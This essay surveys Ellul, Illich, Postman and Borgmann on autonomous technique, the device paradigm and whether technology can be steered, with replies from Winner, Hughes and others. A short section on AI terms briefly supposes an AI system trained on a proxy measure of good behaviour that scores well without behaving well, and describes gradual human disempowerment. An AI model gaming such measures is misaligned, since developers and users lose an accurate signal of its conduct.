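# Autonomous technique and the device paradigm: Ellul, Illich, Postman and Borgmann on technological society

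## What are these critics objecting to?

Jacques Ellul, Ivan Illich, Albert Borgmann and Neil Postman wrote some of the best-known general criticisms of modern technology published between the 1950s and the 1990s. Ellul was a French professor of law, Illich a Catholic priest from Vienna, Borgmann a German-American philosopher, and Postman an American scholar of education and the media. They never formed a school, and they disagreed about what technology is and how far people can still steer it. But they all rejected the view that technology is a neutral means, good or bad depending on how people use it.

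### The neutral-tool view

These critics object to a view that most people hold in some version without naming it. On this view, people use tools to serve their purposes, and praise or blame belongs to the purposes. The usual example is a knife, which can cut meat or kill someone.

Ellul thought the comparison to a knife failed for modern technology. His former student and assistant Chastenet (2024) explains in *Tool & Technology* that, for Ellul, once a whole society runs on technical advances, nobody can take only their good side. Someone can own a knife and never stab anyone, but a country cannot put a car in every household without traffic jams, pollution and mining.

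A defender of the neutral-tool view can count the jams and fumes as drawbacks, weigh them against the benefits, and still think of the car as a means. The more serious problem for this view is that a means can change the ends people use it for.

Suppose a family buys a car to reach a shop three miles away, a trip it used to make by bus, and its neighbours do the same. The bus company loses passengers and cuts the service. A larger shop with a car park opens at the edge of town, the old shop closes, and builders put the next few hundred houses where only drivers can live. Twenty years later the family drives ten miles for bread. The car is still a means, but mass car ownership helped create the need it now meets. *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems* quotes Illich's 1974 book on transport, which says that motor vehicles "create the remoteness which they alone can shrink".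 Hanks and Hanks (2015), in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, add that the process also changes what counts as a sensible alternative. Once people live in scattered single-family houses far from shops, schools and work, a subway stops making sense. Nobody in this example used a car badly, so distinguishing good uses from bad ones doesn't help describe what went wrong.

A fair objection is that planners and governments wrote the zoning rules and paid for the roads, and that some European cities kept their trams and corner shops through the same decades. This counts against the claim that the car made the suburb inevitable. But I still don't think the neutral-tool view holds, because where suburbs did grow up around the car, people's purposes changed along with their means.

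Hanks and Hanks, drawing on Ellul and the political scientist Langdon Winner, argue that the error comes from a change of scale. The idea of a person choosing a tool for a job fits a carpenter with a hammer. Applying it to a national road system treats society as one large person with one set of intentions. But the engineers, officials, dealers and drivers each understand and control a small part of the system, and nobody controls the whole.

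Of the four, Borgmann conceded the most to the view that technology is a neutral tool. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, he called this view "unassailable" for any single case, such as turning on the television to follow a hurricane. He objected that judging devices one at a time never yields a judgement on a life full of them.

### Four authors, four books

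Ellul (1912–1994) spent nearly all his life in Bordeaux. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he farmed, worked with the Resistance and helped Jewish families to escape. *Technique and Control* describes two lasting commitments from his student years, to Marx, whom he first read in 1930, and to Christianity, to which he converted in 1932. His main book on technology, *La Technique*, appeared in French in 1954 and in English, as *The Technological Society*, in 1964. By "technique" he meant all the methods, in any activity, that people have worked out by reason for the sake of "absolute efficiency", so a personnel test or a propaganda campaign counts as much as a turbine. In *Perspectives on Our Age* (Ellul, 2004), he gives technique the role that Marx gave capital. His central claim is that technique now develops according to its own requirements, while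 morals, politics and economics adapt to it.

Illich (1926–2002) came to the subject through the Church. He served as a parish priest among Puerto Ricans in New York, then ran a centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where he taught American missionaries to question their mission. The Vatican subjected him to a formal inquisition in 1968 and banned the centre the next year. After that, as Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich*, he left Church service and turned to schools, medicine and law. *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) is the most general of the short books that followed, and it counts hospitals and school systems as "tools" along with hammers. Its central claim is that tools serve people up to a certain scale and power, and beyond that begin to defeat their own purposes. Illich wanted societies to keep to "convivial" tools, which people can use freely for their own ends.

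Borgmann (1937–2023) grew up in Freiburg, took his doctorate in Munich and taught at the University of Montana from 1970 to 2020. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he argued that modern technology follows one pattern, the "device paradigm", in which hidden machinery supplies people with goods on demand and so crowds out the skilled and shared activities that gave their lives a centre. The standard example is a thermostat replacing a wood fire.

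Postman (1931–2003) taught at New York University and was already famous for *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), an attack on television, when he published *Technopoly* in 1992. He used the word "technopoly" for a culture that takes its authority, aims and satisfactions from technology. The book's central claim is that the United States had become such a culture and had lost the traditions it could have used to judge its own inventions. An acquaintance writing for Grandparents of Media Literacy considered him "a cautious optimist" despite his sardonic manner.

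The four critics object to different things. Ellul writes about methods, Illich about tools and institutions, Borgmann about a way of dealing with the world, and Postman about a culture. A good argument against one of them may not apply to the other three. None of them holds that technology is simply bad. Ellul expressly denied that he was trying to show this, though his tone has convinced many readers that he was.

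### Who read whom

The best-documented link runs from Ellul to Illich. Ellul's *La Technique* had gone almost unnoticed in France, and its translator, John Wilkinson, could find only one review, in the London *Times*, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. The novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the book to Wilkinson's colleagues in California. In 1965 Wilkinson gave Illich a copy of the translation in Santa Barbara. Illich described the meeting in a speech excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Technique, Perception, and Friendship*.

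Illich gave that speech in Bordeaux in November 1993, with Ellul in the room. In Chastenet's version, he called Ellul "Master Jacques" and credited him with changing his path for thirty years. The Ellul Forum's *Remembering Ivan Illich & Katharine Temple* (2003) gives forty, but thirty fits the meeting in Santa Barbara. Speeches in someone's honour tend to be generous, and the acknowledgements in Illich's *Tools For Conviviality* (1973) name six people who influenced his ideas, but not Ellul. Still, the debt looks real. Illich said that the concept of technique had helped him see how modern services absorb their own clients. He also thought that Ellul portrayed everything as bleak, a charge Chastenet rejects.

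*Postscript: Tools for Conviviality* (2022) records that Ellul in turn made pointed use of Illich's book and praised it in *Le Système technicien* (1977, in English *The Technological System*), his sequel to *La Technique*.

The evidence is thinner for Postman and Borgmann. The New Atlantis describes Postman as influenced by Ellul, and he also adopted the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that the form of a medium shapes what people can say in it. Borgmann owed Ellul little. The philosopher Carl Mitcham, a friend of Borgmann's for almost fifty years, writes that he "seldom if ever" referred to Ellul. Borgmann did so in his 1984 book, which criticises Ellul for using technology "to explain everything" while leaving technique itself obscure. Illich's circle at Penn State University planned to discuss Borgmann's work in 1992. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann,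 Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, reports the plan but not the discussion, which he missed because of an injury.

When Illich repeats a point of Ellul's, he is partly passing on what he learned from him. Borgmann reached similar conclusions by a different route, so his agreement is better evidence that they are describing something real.

Three earlier thinkers stand behind the group:

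- Max Weber, the German sociologist, argued that the efficient pursuit of goals was displacing tradition and shared values, and that the resulting economic order had closed around people like an "iron cage".
- Lewis Mumford, the American historian, described modern technical society as a "megamachine", a single system with human beings among its parts.
- Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher, argued that modern technology is less an instrument than a way of seeing, in which everything shows up as a resource.

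In *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) interprets Ellul's concept of technique as a development of Weber's theory. Borgmann started from Heidegger. Ellul had not read Heidegger and thought his politics disqualified him.

### Borgmann's three kinds of theory

In his 1984 book, Borgmann sorted theories of technology into instrumental, substantive and pluralist ones. Instrumentalists hold a scholarly version of the neutral-tool view. They see technology as a continuation of the ancient human habit of making tools, and think the only serious question is what to use them for. In a substantive theory, technology is a force in its own right that fundamentally shapes a society's institutions and values. Pluralists deny that any such single force exists. They see many technologies with many histories and conflicting effects, and want to study them case by case.

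Ellul is the standard example of a substantive theorist. *In and Out of Control* groups him with Heidegger, though Ellul attributes the displacement of other values to ordinary social causes. Illich fits less neatly. His account of oversized institutions sounds substantive, but he believed that a society could choose its tools and limit them through political decisions. Postman's diagnosis of America is close to Ellul's, but he was more hopeful because he thought education could still equip people to resist.

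Borgmann did not intend his own theory to fit any of the categories in his scheme. He admired the boldness of substantive theories but rejected their determinism, because he thought people could reform technology and push it into the background of their lives. He thought pluralists were right about the complexity of technology but missed its pattern. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, nevertheless counts Borgmann among the substantive theorists, arguing that he too describes one form of technical action that threatens other values as it spreads. Feenberg has a point, because someone can believe that people are able to change the pattern of technology and still believe that there is only one.

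None of the four is a pluralist, and much of the later criticism of them comes from pluralists. The writer Evgeny Morozov, whom The New Atlantis quotes, wanted to drop all talk of "'Technology' with a big T" and ask what particular technologies do. Achterhuis gives a reason to take this demand seriously. He examined Mumford's argument that Americans were already living in Huxley's *Brave New World* and found that Mumford relied on forecasts, essays and a Victorian novel, but no study of how Americans lived with their new machines.

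### Four terms from the debate about AI

Ellul, Illich and Postman died before today's AI systems existed, and Borgmann died soon after the first popular chatbots appeared. The terms below come from later writers, but they name problems about means and ends that the four critics described in other words.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Schools care about learning, which is hard to measure, so they measure test scores.

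*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of a measure. A teacher who glances at test scores to see who needs help applies very little, while a state that closes schools with low scores applies a great deal. Everyone in those schools then has a reason to raise scores by whatever means work, including drilling pupils on the test. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they train a system to score well on a measure of good behaviour.

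*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. The word also applies to institutions. For example, a school that raises its test scores while its pupils learn less is poorly aligned with the parents who pay for it. Any use of the word leaves open which people are meant and whether they would still want the result on reflection.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. Employers listen to workers partly because they need them, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour. If AI did the work, those reasons would weaken, even if every system did what its owner asked. Hanks and Hanks open their essay with a different fear, Bill Gates's worry in 2015 that machines might one day become intelligent enough to be a concern in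 themselves. Gradual disempowerment could happen without machines rebelling, through a long series of individually reasonable choices like those that leave the family driving ten miles for bread.

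## How does technique expand by itself, on Ellul's account?

In the second chapter of *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) lists the features that, in his view, separate modern technique from everything before it, and argues that together they keep it growing whatever anybody intends. The chapter is hard to pin down, partly because he writes about technique as though it were a person that "worships nothing, respects nothing". He didn't mean this literally, and later wrote in *The Technological System* that the system "has no intention and no objective" (Ellul, 1980). His claims are about what people do once certain methods exist, and they are easier to test when restated that way.

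### What counts as technique

Ellul defines technique as the totality of rational methods that have "absolute efficiency" in every field. The efficiency is absolute only "for a given stage of development", meaning the best anyone has achieved so far. He thought technique began with machines and then spread beyond them. Nineteenth-century towns had not been built for factories, and slums and disorder followed when the factories arrived. Planners, managers and officials then reorganised housing, work and government around the factories, and this reorganisation is also technique by Ellul's definition.

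Ellul considered two features of technique, rationality and artificiality, too obvious to discuss at length. Technique is rational because it replaces habit and personal flair with a procedure, as when people divide up a job or set production norms. It is artificial because it replaces a natural environment with a manufactured one, as when engineers lead a waterfall into the pipes of a hydroelectric plant. He expected that soon no natural environment would remain.

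Ellul accepts that technical thinking is old, but he argues that the same technique can matter differently in different surroundings. A sceptic could object that none of this is new, and the French economist Jean Fourastié joked that the first man to see a bronze sword probably felt as threatened as people now feel by the atom bomb. Ellul partly agrees, because Archimedes, designing his engines of war, thought in the same way as an engineer who improves a motor. But he compares techniques to fifty identical shells. If forty-nine go off in a remote place and the fiftieth lands among a platoon of soldiers, the last has very different results even though the explosion is the same.

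### What held earlier techniques back

Until the eighteenth century, on Ellul's account, technique covered only a small part of life in every society. When a New England family called its neighbours together for a working "bee", the work was mostly an excuse for company. People also had few tools and seldom looked for new ones, because they relied on skill to make up for crude instruments.

Techniques also used to stay local. Roman law stopped at the Roman borders, whereas Turkey and Japan both adopted Napoleon's code. Techniques changed slowly, and often for reasons that had little to do with efficiency. The great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers came in at least nine forms, because each smith had his own methods and tastes. Above all, people could refuse them. A Roman could become a hermit, and the empire could do little about it. Today, Ellul says, a community can't refuse a highway,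 a power line or a dam.

This history is too simple. Printing spread quickly and widely, with presses set up across most of western Europe within fifty years of Gutenberg's first books. Some people were also much freer to walk away than others. Ellul remarks that slaves were a minority in most of the societies that kept them, but they still lacked that freedom.

The broad contrast in speed and reach is harder to dispute, and Ellul explains it in ordinary historical terms. He thinks five conditions came together for the first time in the eighteenth century: a long build-up of earlier inventions, a growing population, a favourable economy, a society that was easy to rearrange, and a clear intention to apply technical methods. Countries that lacked some of these conditions, such as Spain and Russia, had inventors but little technical growth.

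### Automatism, or why 4 is greater than 3

Automatism is the claim that people adopt the most efficient known method without any real choice. Ellul argues that once someone has measured the results of two technical methods, people no more choose between them than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. The better method "asserts itself inescapably". He says the person who seems to be deciding is only "a device for recording effects and results", and that a machine could do the job. In his first example, when surgeons learn to perform an operation that used to be impossible, the operation "is not an object of choice".

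The comparison works only if everyone agrees on a single measure. Any two numbers on one scale have an order, but two pairs of numbers may not. Suppose that doctors can treat a throat cancer in two ways, with these invented results for every 100 patients:

| Treatment | Alive after five years | Of these, able to speak normally |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 80 | 10 |
| Radiotherapy | 70 | 60 |

The operation saves more lives, but radiotherapy saves more voices. To rank them, someone has to judge how much life without a normal voice is worth compared with life with one. If life with a normal voice has the value 1 and life without one has the value *v*, the operation scores 10 + 70*v* and radiotherapy scores 60 + 10*v*. The operation scores higher only if *v* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. A patient who puts *v* at 0.9 should have the operation, by 73 to 69, while a singer who puts it at 0.7 should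 have radiotherapy, by 67 to 59. Both patients have the same measurements, but these alone can't determine which treatment is "most efficient", because that also depends on how each patient values life without a normal voice.

Ellul comes close to conceding this. He mentions firms that concentrated their factories and later dispersed them, and others that gave up high output for steadier output, even if each worker then produced less. He counts these changes as further gains in efficiency because the firms had found the old method deficient "from another point of view". But if there is always another point of view, somebody has to choose one. If abandoning an efficient method always counts as another kind of efficiency, no decision could count against automatism.

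A narrower version of Ellul's claim holds. Once an institution has settled on one measure, such as cost per unit, the choice between methods can become nearly automatic, and the official who makes it has little to decide. Ellul thought modern people had settled on yield, and he may well be right about many factories. But in those cases people made the important choice earlier, when they chose the measure.

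Ellul also extends automatism to activities that nobody had organised technically before. Politics depended on finesse and luck until Lenin worked out a method that even a mediocre politician could apply with fair results. Opponents then had to find a method of their own or lose. This argument from competition is separate from the arithmetic one.

Businesses seem to have sometimes turned down the more efficient method because it didn't pay, which is awkward for Ellul's account. Companies bought the patents to new machines to keep them off the market, and in 1933 a buyer acquired the machines of England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. Ellul concluded from such cases, like the Marxists, that capitalism couldn't keep up with technical progress and that automatism would crush it. But capitalism outlasted the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991.

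### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Besides automatism, which concerns the methods people adopt, Ellul describes self-augmentation, in which new methods come mostly from those already in use. He thinks lone geniuses matter less and less as factory workers drop ideas into suggestion boxes, thousands of teachers adjust the way they teach, and the small improvements accumulate until a large one becomes easy. He points out that by 1939 atomic researchers in five countries had reached almost the same point. Methods also spread from one use to another. Engineers used the internal-combustion engine for cars and then for submarines, and operational research, which specialists devised for certain military decisions, turned out to suit decisions of almost any kind.

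He sums up the process in two laws:

1. In a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to grow by geometric rather than arithmetic progression.

Ellul's first law allows more exceptions than its wording suggests. He limits it to one civilisation because societies that collapse do lose techniques. He also applies it only to technique as a whole, since any single technique may run into a barrier. He defends the law by comparing progress to counting, where you can always add 1 to the number you have reached. But this shows only that progress has no logical end. Whether it continues depends on what people choose to do and whether they run out of what they need.

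Ellul expects technique to grow in a geometric progression, where each step multiplies by the same amount (2, 4, 8, 16), rather than an arithmetic one, where each step adds the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8). He expects this because techniques combine. Propaganda, for instance, came out of communications, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government, and then became a technique in its own right.

How fast the number of combinations grows depends on whether one counts only pairs or combinations of any size. A society with *n* techniques can pair them in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways, so 10 techniques give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. Doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs, which is faster than linear growth but not geometric. Combinations of any size do grow geometrically, because each additional technique doubles the number of possible subsets. Ten techniques have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have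 1,048,576.

But most of these combinations, such as dentistry with sail-making, are worthless. The rate of growth depends on how many combinations work and how many people have the time and money to try them. If one pair in ten worked, 10 techniques would produce four or five new ones and 20 would produce 19, which is faster than a geometric progression. If the share of useful pairs fell quickly enough as the number of pairs grew, growth would be very slow.

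Ellul does not measure the number of techniques or the share of combinations that succeed. His only growth figure is that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. He cites no source for this figure, which would imply a more than 32,000-fold increase. Even if it were right, it would count only people, and progress may not speed up in proportion to the number of people working.

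Ellul's case is stronger when he turns to the problems that techniques create. To make housework easier, manufacturers sold units that grind up kitchen waste and wash it down the sink. The waste polluted the rivers that supplied towns with drinking water. Bacteria can break such waste down, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so engineers had to find a way to add oxygen to rivers, a task nobody wanted when they bought the units. We can explain this without a theory of combinations, simply by supposing that people would rather fix a nuisance than give up a convenience. Ellul doesn't consider removing the units, and in his later book he tries to explain why societies so rarely do that sort of thing.

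### Monism and the linking of techniques

Ellul uses "monism" to mean that all techniques form one whole, which is why he thinks nobody can take only their good side. Monism gives him another argument against the view that techniques are neutral tools. He says a technique is already a way of using something, so a driver who runs over his neighbour has committed a crime with the car rather than found another technical use for it.

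Ellul's main example is the police. In 1951 the French police were building files on everyone they had ever suspected of anything, even if there had been no legal proceedings, and they had a punched-card index that let them search crimes by the hour, the weapon or the goods stolen. Everybody wanted them to catch criminals. But to be sure of doing that, the police need to know about people who aren't criminals, so the files keep growing without any plot by the government.

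Ellul is perceptive about record-keeping here, but he goes much too far when he concludes that police technique must turn the whole nation into a concentration camp, though an administrative one without the usual suffering. He names Canada and New Zealand as countries where police power was already highly organised, but offers no evidence about either. Police forces with similar equipment behave very differently under different laws, which is hard to explain if a technique is inseparable from its use.

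The atomic bomb is another doubtful case. Ellul claims that scientists had to develop the bomb before they could produce atomic power, because power stations pose all the bomb's problems and more. Yet physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in 1942, before anyone had a bomb, and Canada built nuclear power stations without ever making one. The bomb came first for political reasons, since governments, as Ellul himself concedes, steered the research towards a weapon by funding it during a war.

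The history of the English textile industry shows how one technique leads to another. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use it up. Each machine created a shortage or a glut that someone could profit from by inventing the next one.

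Ellul then follows the chain much further. Factories needed finance and transport, and they drew in crowds of workers, whose cities needed planning. City life was wretched, so people needed amusement, which the film industry supplied. The economy needed a stronger state to coordinate it, and the state needed propaganda to make people cooperate willingly. Ellul says "necessity" governs every step, but it explains the early links better than the later ones. A glut of yarn clearly encourages someone to build a faster loom. Miserable city-dwellers had options besides the cinema, and many went to church, joined a union or moved away.

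### The same methods everywhere

Ellul uses "universalism" to mean the spread of technique to every country and every part of life. His most convincing example is a small one, the oil harbour at Lavera, near Marseille. Modern tankers carried more than 30,000 tons, and existing French ports couldn't take them directly. Small boats had to unload them, which added about three dollars a ton to the cost, so France needed a new harbour. No one forced France to copy other countries' harbours, but Lavera had to take the same ships, so its builders followed the international standards for channel depth, docks and storage.

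Ellul's larger claims have held up less well. He thought that non-Western civilisations were collapsing on contact with Western methods, and that technique had "already gained its victory over Buddhism", though habits of life and thought might linger for two or three generations. Roughly that much time has passed, and several hundred million people are still Buddhists. He could answer that they work, travel and govern themselves by the same methods as everyone else, and that only the appearance of a different civilisation remains. He said that the one best way would vary with the country and the climate, but he treated any such variation as superficial from the start, so no surviving culture could count as evidence against him.

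### What autonomy means

The last feature on the list is autonomy, Ellul's central claim that technique follows its own requirements. He begins with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements to find the quickest way to do each task. Taylor treated a factory as a closed organism, and his job did not include asking what it made or why.

Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, specialists judge technical questions by technical standards and leave the purpose to someone else, as Taylor did and most engineers do. On the strong reading, nobody sets the purpose, or the purpose they set makes no difference. Ellul asserts the strong version when he calls technique "the prime mover of all the rest", but much of his evidence supports only the weak one. For instance, he says that a police force becomes fully autonomous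 when legislators make it legally independent of them. But in that case politicians chose to grant the independence, and other politicians could refuse to.

Ellul also tries to answer the most obvious objection, that states intervene in technical matters all the time. He says that a government intervening for moral or sentimental reasons achieves nothing or does harm, and that one which achieves something must have used a political technique, so one technique has merely acted on another. This argument has the same fault as his defence of automatism, because he has decided how to classify every success before looking at any.

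Even in 1954, though, Ellul saw limits to autonomy. He accepts that technique depends on physical and biological laws, and he uses bread to show what happens when it meets them. Dough contains live yeast and doesn't behave like metal. The first mechanised bakeries, which tried to make the bread people already liked, needed so many extra steps and pauses that they saved no time and took more workers than the old ones. Manufacturers then altered the bread to suit the machines, and they eventually succeeded because the public came to like the new bread. This illustrates autonomy better than the example of the police, because it shows how autonomy could come about.

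### Computers and the missing feedback

By 1977, when his second book on the subject appeared in French, Ellul thought his earlier description was out of date. In the 1950s technique had been growing anarchically in every field, with few connections between fields. It had since become a system of large subsystems, such as air transport, city administration and scientific research, held together by a constant exchange of information.

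The computer joined them, and Ellul calls it "the correlation factor in the technological system". Air traffic controllers can track aircraft only because machines continually pass data between the planes and many centres on the ground. A government that used to pay its staff ministry by ministry can have a single agency pay everyone. He thought the computer's importance lay in these connections, and that it was a mistake to judge it by how fast it calculated. With good foresight, he already proposed speaking of "electronic communications systems" instead of separate computers, telephones and televisions.

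Ellul was much less successful at predicting what a single machine could do. He reported that machine translation had failed, placed chess-playing computers "in the realm of fancy" and wrote that the computer had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". In 1976, a year before the book came out, two mathematicians used a computer to solve a problem more than a century old, proving that four colours are enough for any map. Machines now translate, beat every human chess champion and find proofs of their own.

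The new book's most useful idea is that this system has no feedback. Ellul uses "feedback" to mean that someone notices a bad result and changes the process that caused it. He contrasts this with compensation, where the process continues and people add something to deal with the damage. In the case of the kitchen sinks, cleaning the rivers is compensation, and feedback would mean no longer washing the waste into them. He thinks modern societies are very good at compensation. They respond to the loneliness of city life with social services and to the dullness of routine with television and holidays, and each remedy becomes one more technique.

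Ellul gives two reasons why harmful techniques are rarely corrected at the source. First, much of the harm is to things that technical data don't capture, such as the quality of life. Second, so many decisions, devices and investments depend on an existing method that it is hard to start again. French builders, for example, had been putting up the same kind of cheap housing for twenty years, although it was disastrous for the people who lived in it. Similarly, once work on the supersonic airliner Concorde had begun, its backers had to finish it.

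Ellul knew this made his system an odd one, since most theorists consider feedback essential to a system. He didn't rule out correction. Computers could register much of the missing information, but a human being would have to bring it back to the point where decisions begin. That person would be acting from outside the system, and Ellul says this runs "counter to autonomy".

Societies do sometimes restrict or abandon a technology, however. The United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972. New York City kept food-waste grinders out of most of its kitchens for years to protect its sewers and waterways, and lifted the ban only in 1997. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and have flown no supersonic passenger service since. Ellul could point out that farmers moved on to other insecticides, that New Yorkers eventually got their grinders, and that Concorde flew for 27 years. The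 examples suggest that feedback exists but is slow and often late, which is still a serious problem.

In the same book, Ellul answers critics who said that he had left people out. He compares himself to a chemist who describes a reaction "all things being equal", knowing that in a real laboratory they never are. He says he wanted to describe the canvas on which people act, not to deny that they act. He admits that states intervene and that politicians sometimes overrule technicians, though he thinks the results are generally disastrous. He also warns against writers who assume that every laboratory discovery will soon be part of daily life, because no technology can develop "outside a given economic, political, intellectual context".

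The autonomy Ellul had in mind was therefore never absolute. This makes his theory more believable but less forceful. In 1954 he had written that economic and political developments did not condition technical progress. If they do, as he later allowed, the question is how much. The comparison with chemistry doesn't help answer it, because nobody can hold a society's other conditions steady and measure what remains, as a chemist can in an experiment.

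### Four theses on the price of progress

In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), his last large book on the subject, Ellul set out four theses on what he called the ambivalence of technical progress:

- All technical progress has a price.
- At each stage it raises more and larger problems than it solves.
- Its harmful effects can't be separated from its beneficial ones.
- It always has effects that nobody foresaw.

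An "ambivalent" technique, unlike a neutral tool, does both good and harm, however good the user's intentions.

Ellul had been collecting examples since the 1950s. When companies explored the Sahara for oil, lorries replaced the camel caravans, chemical waste killed the date palms, the irrigation works fell into disrepair and the local people became poorer. In Brazil, planters cleared forests to grow sugar cane. The rivers turned into torrents, the topsoil washed away and farming became impossible. Ellul insists that greedy people misusing good methods were not to blame, because any agronomist of the time would have called the clearances progress.

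These cases support the first and last theses well, and few people would deny either. The third is right about many techniques when they are new, but engineers sometimes separate the harm from the benefit. For decades oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and it poisoned people. Governments then banned the lead, and cars now run without it. Ellul would reply that the substitutes have drawbacks too, which is no doubt true, but those drawbacks may be smaller.

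Most of the pessimism comes from the second thesis, that progress creates larger problems than it solves. To know this, someone would have to add up both sides, and Ellul had written in the preface to his first book that "no one is capable" of a true account of this kind. When he does compare the two sides, he leaves out a good deal, including longer lives and shorter working weeks, which he says would be conclusive only if a human being were merely an animal or "a production machine".

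Ellul thought that rational farming could feed five billion people, but only with forced labour and "a new kind of slavery". The world's population reached five billion in 1987, the year before he published the theses. Many people were still hungry, but farmers had fed the great majority without anything like the regime he expected.

### The denial of fatalism

Readers of the first book often concluded, understandably, that Ellul thought nothing could be done. At the start of the last chapter, he writes of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He says that humanists who hoped to regain control of their tools were ignorant of the facts.

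Ellul replied to the charge of fatalism in a new foreword for the American edition, dated January 1964. He says the book is about large groups and long trends. Individuals may well act freely, but their choices don't show up at that scale, just as a doctor's forecast of an illness doesn't include the patient's unexpected recovery. He doesn't think people were freer in the past, when taboo and ritual constrained them, but he thinks different forces act on them now. The book describes only the most probable course of events, which will follow if people give up their responsibility for values and care only about adapting and succeeding.

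Ellul names three things that could prove him wrong. A general war could destroy technological society. Enough people could become aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to change direction. God could also intervene, though Ellul keeps this possibility out of his sociology.

This is hard to reconcile with the word "vanity". A forecast that holds unless people decide otherwise is a warning, which makes sense only if they can decide otherwise. The foreword is later and more careful than the chapters, so it is fair to treat it as Ellul's considered view and the flat statements in the chapters as overstatement. But this reading makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory is then consistent with societies either going on as before or changing course.

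Ellul wanted the book to wake people up. He held that people win freedom by overcoming whatever determines them, rather than possessing it by nature, and that the first step is to recognise what determines them. He wrote that he did "not yet know" how to go beyond technique after that.

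## Is technology really beyond human control?

People who say that technology is out of control may mean any of three things:

- Technology has aims of its own.
- Nobody can in fact steer it.
- Anyone who refuses a technology loses to those who adopt it.

None of these claims entails the others. A landslide has no aims, but nobody can steer it. A shopkeeper who refuses bank cards may lose customers to the shop next door, even though a government could ban the cards.

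Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous depends on people being unable to steer it. If governments, voters or engineers regularly chose a direction for technology and got it, calling technique autonomous would mean very little. His claim doesn't require technology to have aims of its own, and in *The Technological System* he writes that it spreads "blindly".

The claim about competition is the best reason for the claim about steering. Ellul uses it in passing when he says that Lenin's opponents had to find a political method of their own or lose. But it proves less than he wants, because it gives a reason why one party can't refuse a technology alone and leaves open whether all the parties could refuse it together.

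### How people lose control of large systems

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is the most sympathetic reply to Ellul. Winner agreed that modern people often can't direct the systems they depend on, but he looked for ordinary causes. One is drift, in which thousands of people make decisions with effects none of them foresaw, and together these take society in a direction nobody chose. Another is what he called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. An organisation that runs a large technical system will try to control its market, influence its regulators, encourage the needs it serves, and find a new mission when the old one runs out. A space agency that has reached the moon still has its rockets, launch sites and engineers, so it looks for another mission that can use them.

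Budgets and careers are enough to explain this behaviour. This supports Ellul's view that technology is hard to steer, but it also gives people a way to intervene, because a legislature can close an agency or cut its budget. Winner later put much of the blame on inattention. Hess (2015) discusses Winner's 1986 phrase "technological somnambulism", which describes how people "sleepwalk through the process of reconstituting the conditions of everyday life". Winner had already suggested a remedy in 1977, one that makes sense only if people can sometimes control technology. He called it "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines. People would deliberately disconnect parts of a technical system for a while to find out what they depended on and whether they wanted it back.

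The historian Thomas Hughes thought that how far people can control a technological system depends on its age. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared the electricity supply of Berlin, Chicago and London. Engineers in all three cities worked with the same physics and could buy much the same generators. By the 1920s a few large stations supplied most of Chicago and Berlin, while London still had dozens of separate utilities and ten different frequencies, largely because local authorities wanted to keep power over their own districts. Politics therefore kept London from adopting the more efficient method for decades, which should be impossible if Ellul is right about automatism. Ellul could answer that Parliament set up a national grid in 1926 and the small systems then gave way. This is a fair point, but he compared choosing the more efficient method to seeing that 4 is greater than 3, and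 a thirty-year delay is hard to reconcile with that.

Hughes called his own theory "technological momentum". Society can easily shape a young system. As the system grows, it acquires factories, along with trained staff, investors and customers who have reasons to keep it going, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. For example, engineers at the German chemical firm BASF had learned before the First World War to make ammonia under very high pressure. After the war they wanted new uses for their skills and equipment, so they began making petrol from coal. The Depression made this petrol far too expensive, and the firm's successor, IG Farben, turned to the Nazi government, which guaranteed it a price.

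Momentum isn't permanent. American car makers had invested in large cars for decades, but the oil embargo of 1973 still pushed them towards smaller ones. If Hughes is right, the claim that people can't steer technology is mostly false of young technologies and often true of old ones. But as the British writer David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can change a technology most easily before they know what it will do.

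### Who decides which design is better

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea of a single most efficient method. Their paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) traces the development of the bicycle. In the 1870s the fastest model had an enormous front wheel, and the rider sat on top of it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous, but many women and older men thought it was unsafe. As long as these groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, no design was best, and makers tried dozens.

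John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888, mainly to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and onlookers found the fat tyres funny. Then riders who used them began to win races, and the tyre became popular as a way to go faster.

This case shows the same gap in automatism as the two cancer treatments, because the groups wanted to use different measures. But the end of the story favours Ellul, since once cyclists were racing, speed was the measure and anyone who kept solid tyres lost. Winner complained in a 1993 essay that studies of this kind follow the groups with a say in a design and neglect those who have no say but live with the results.

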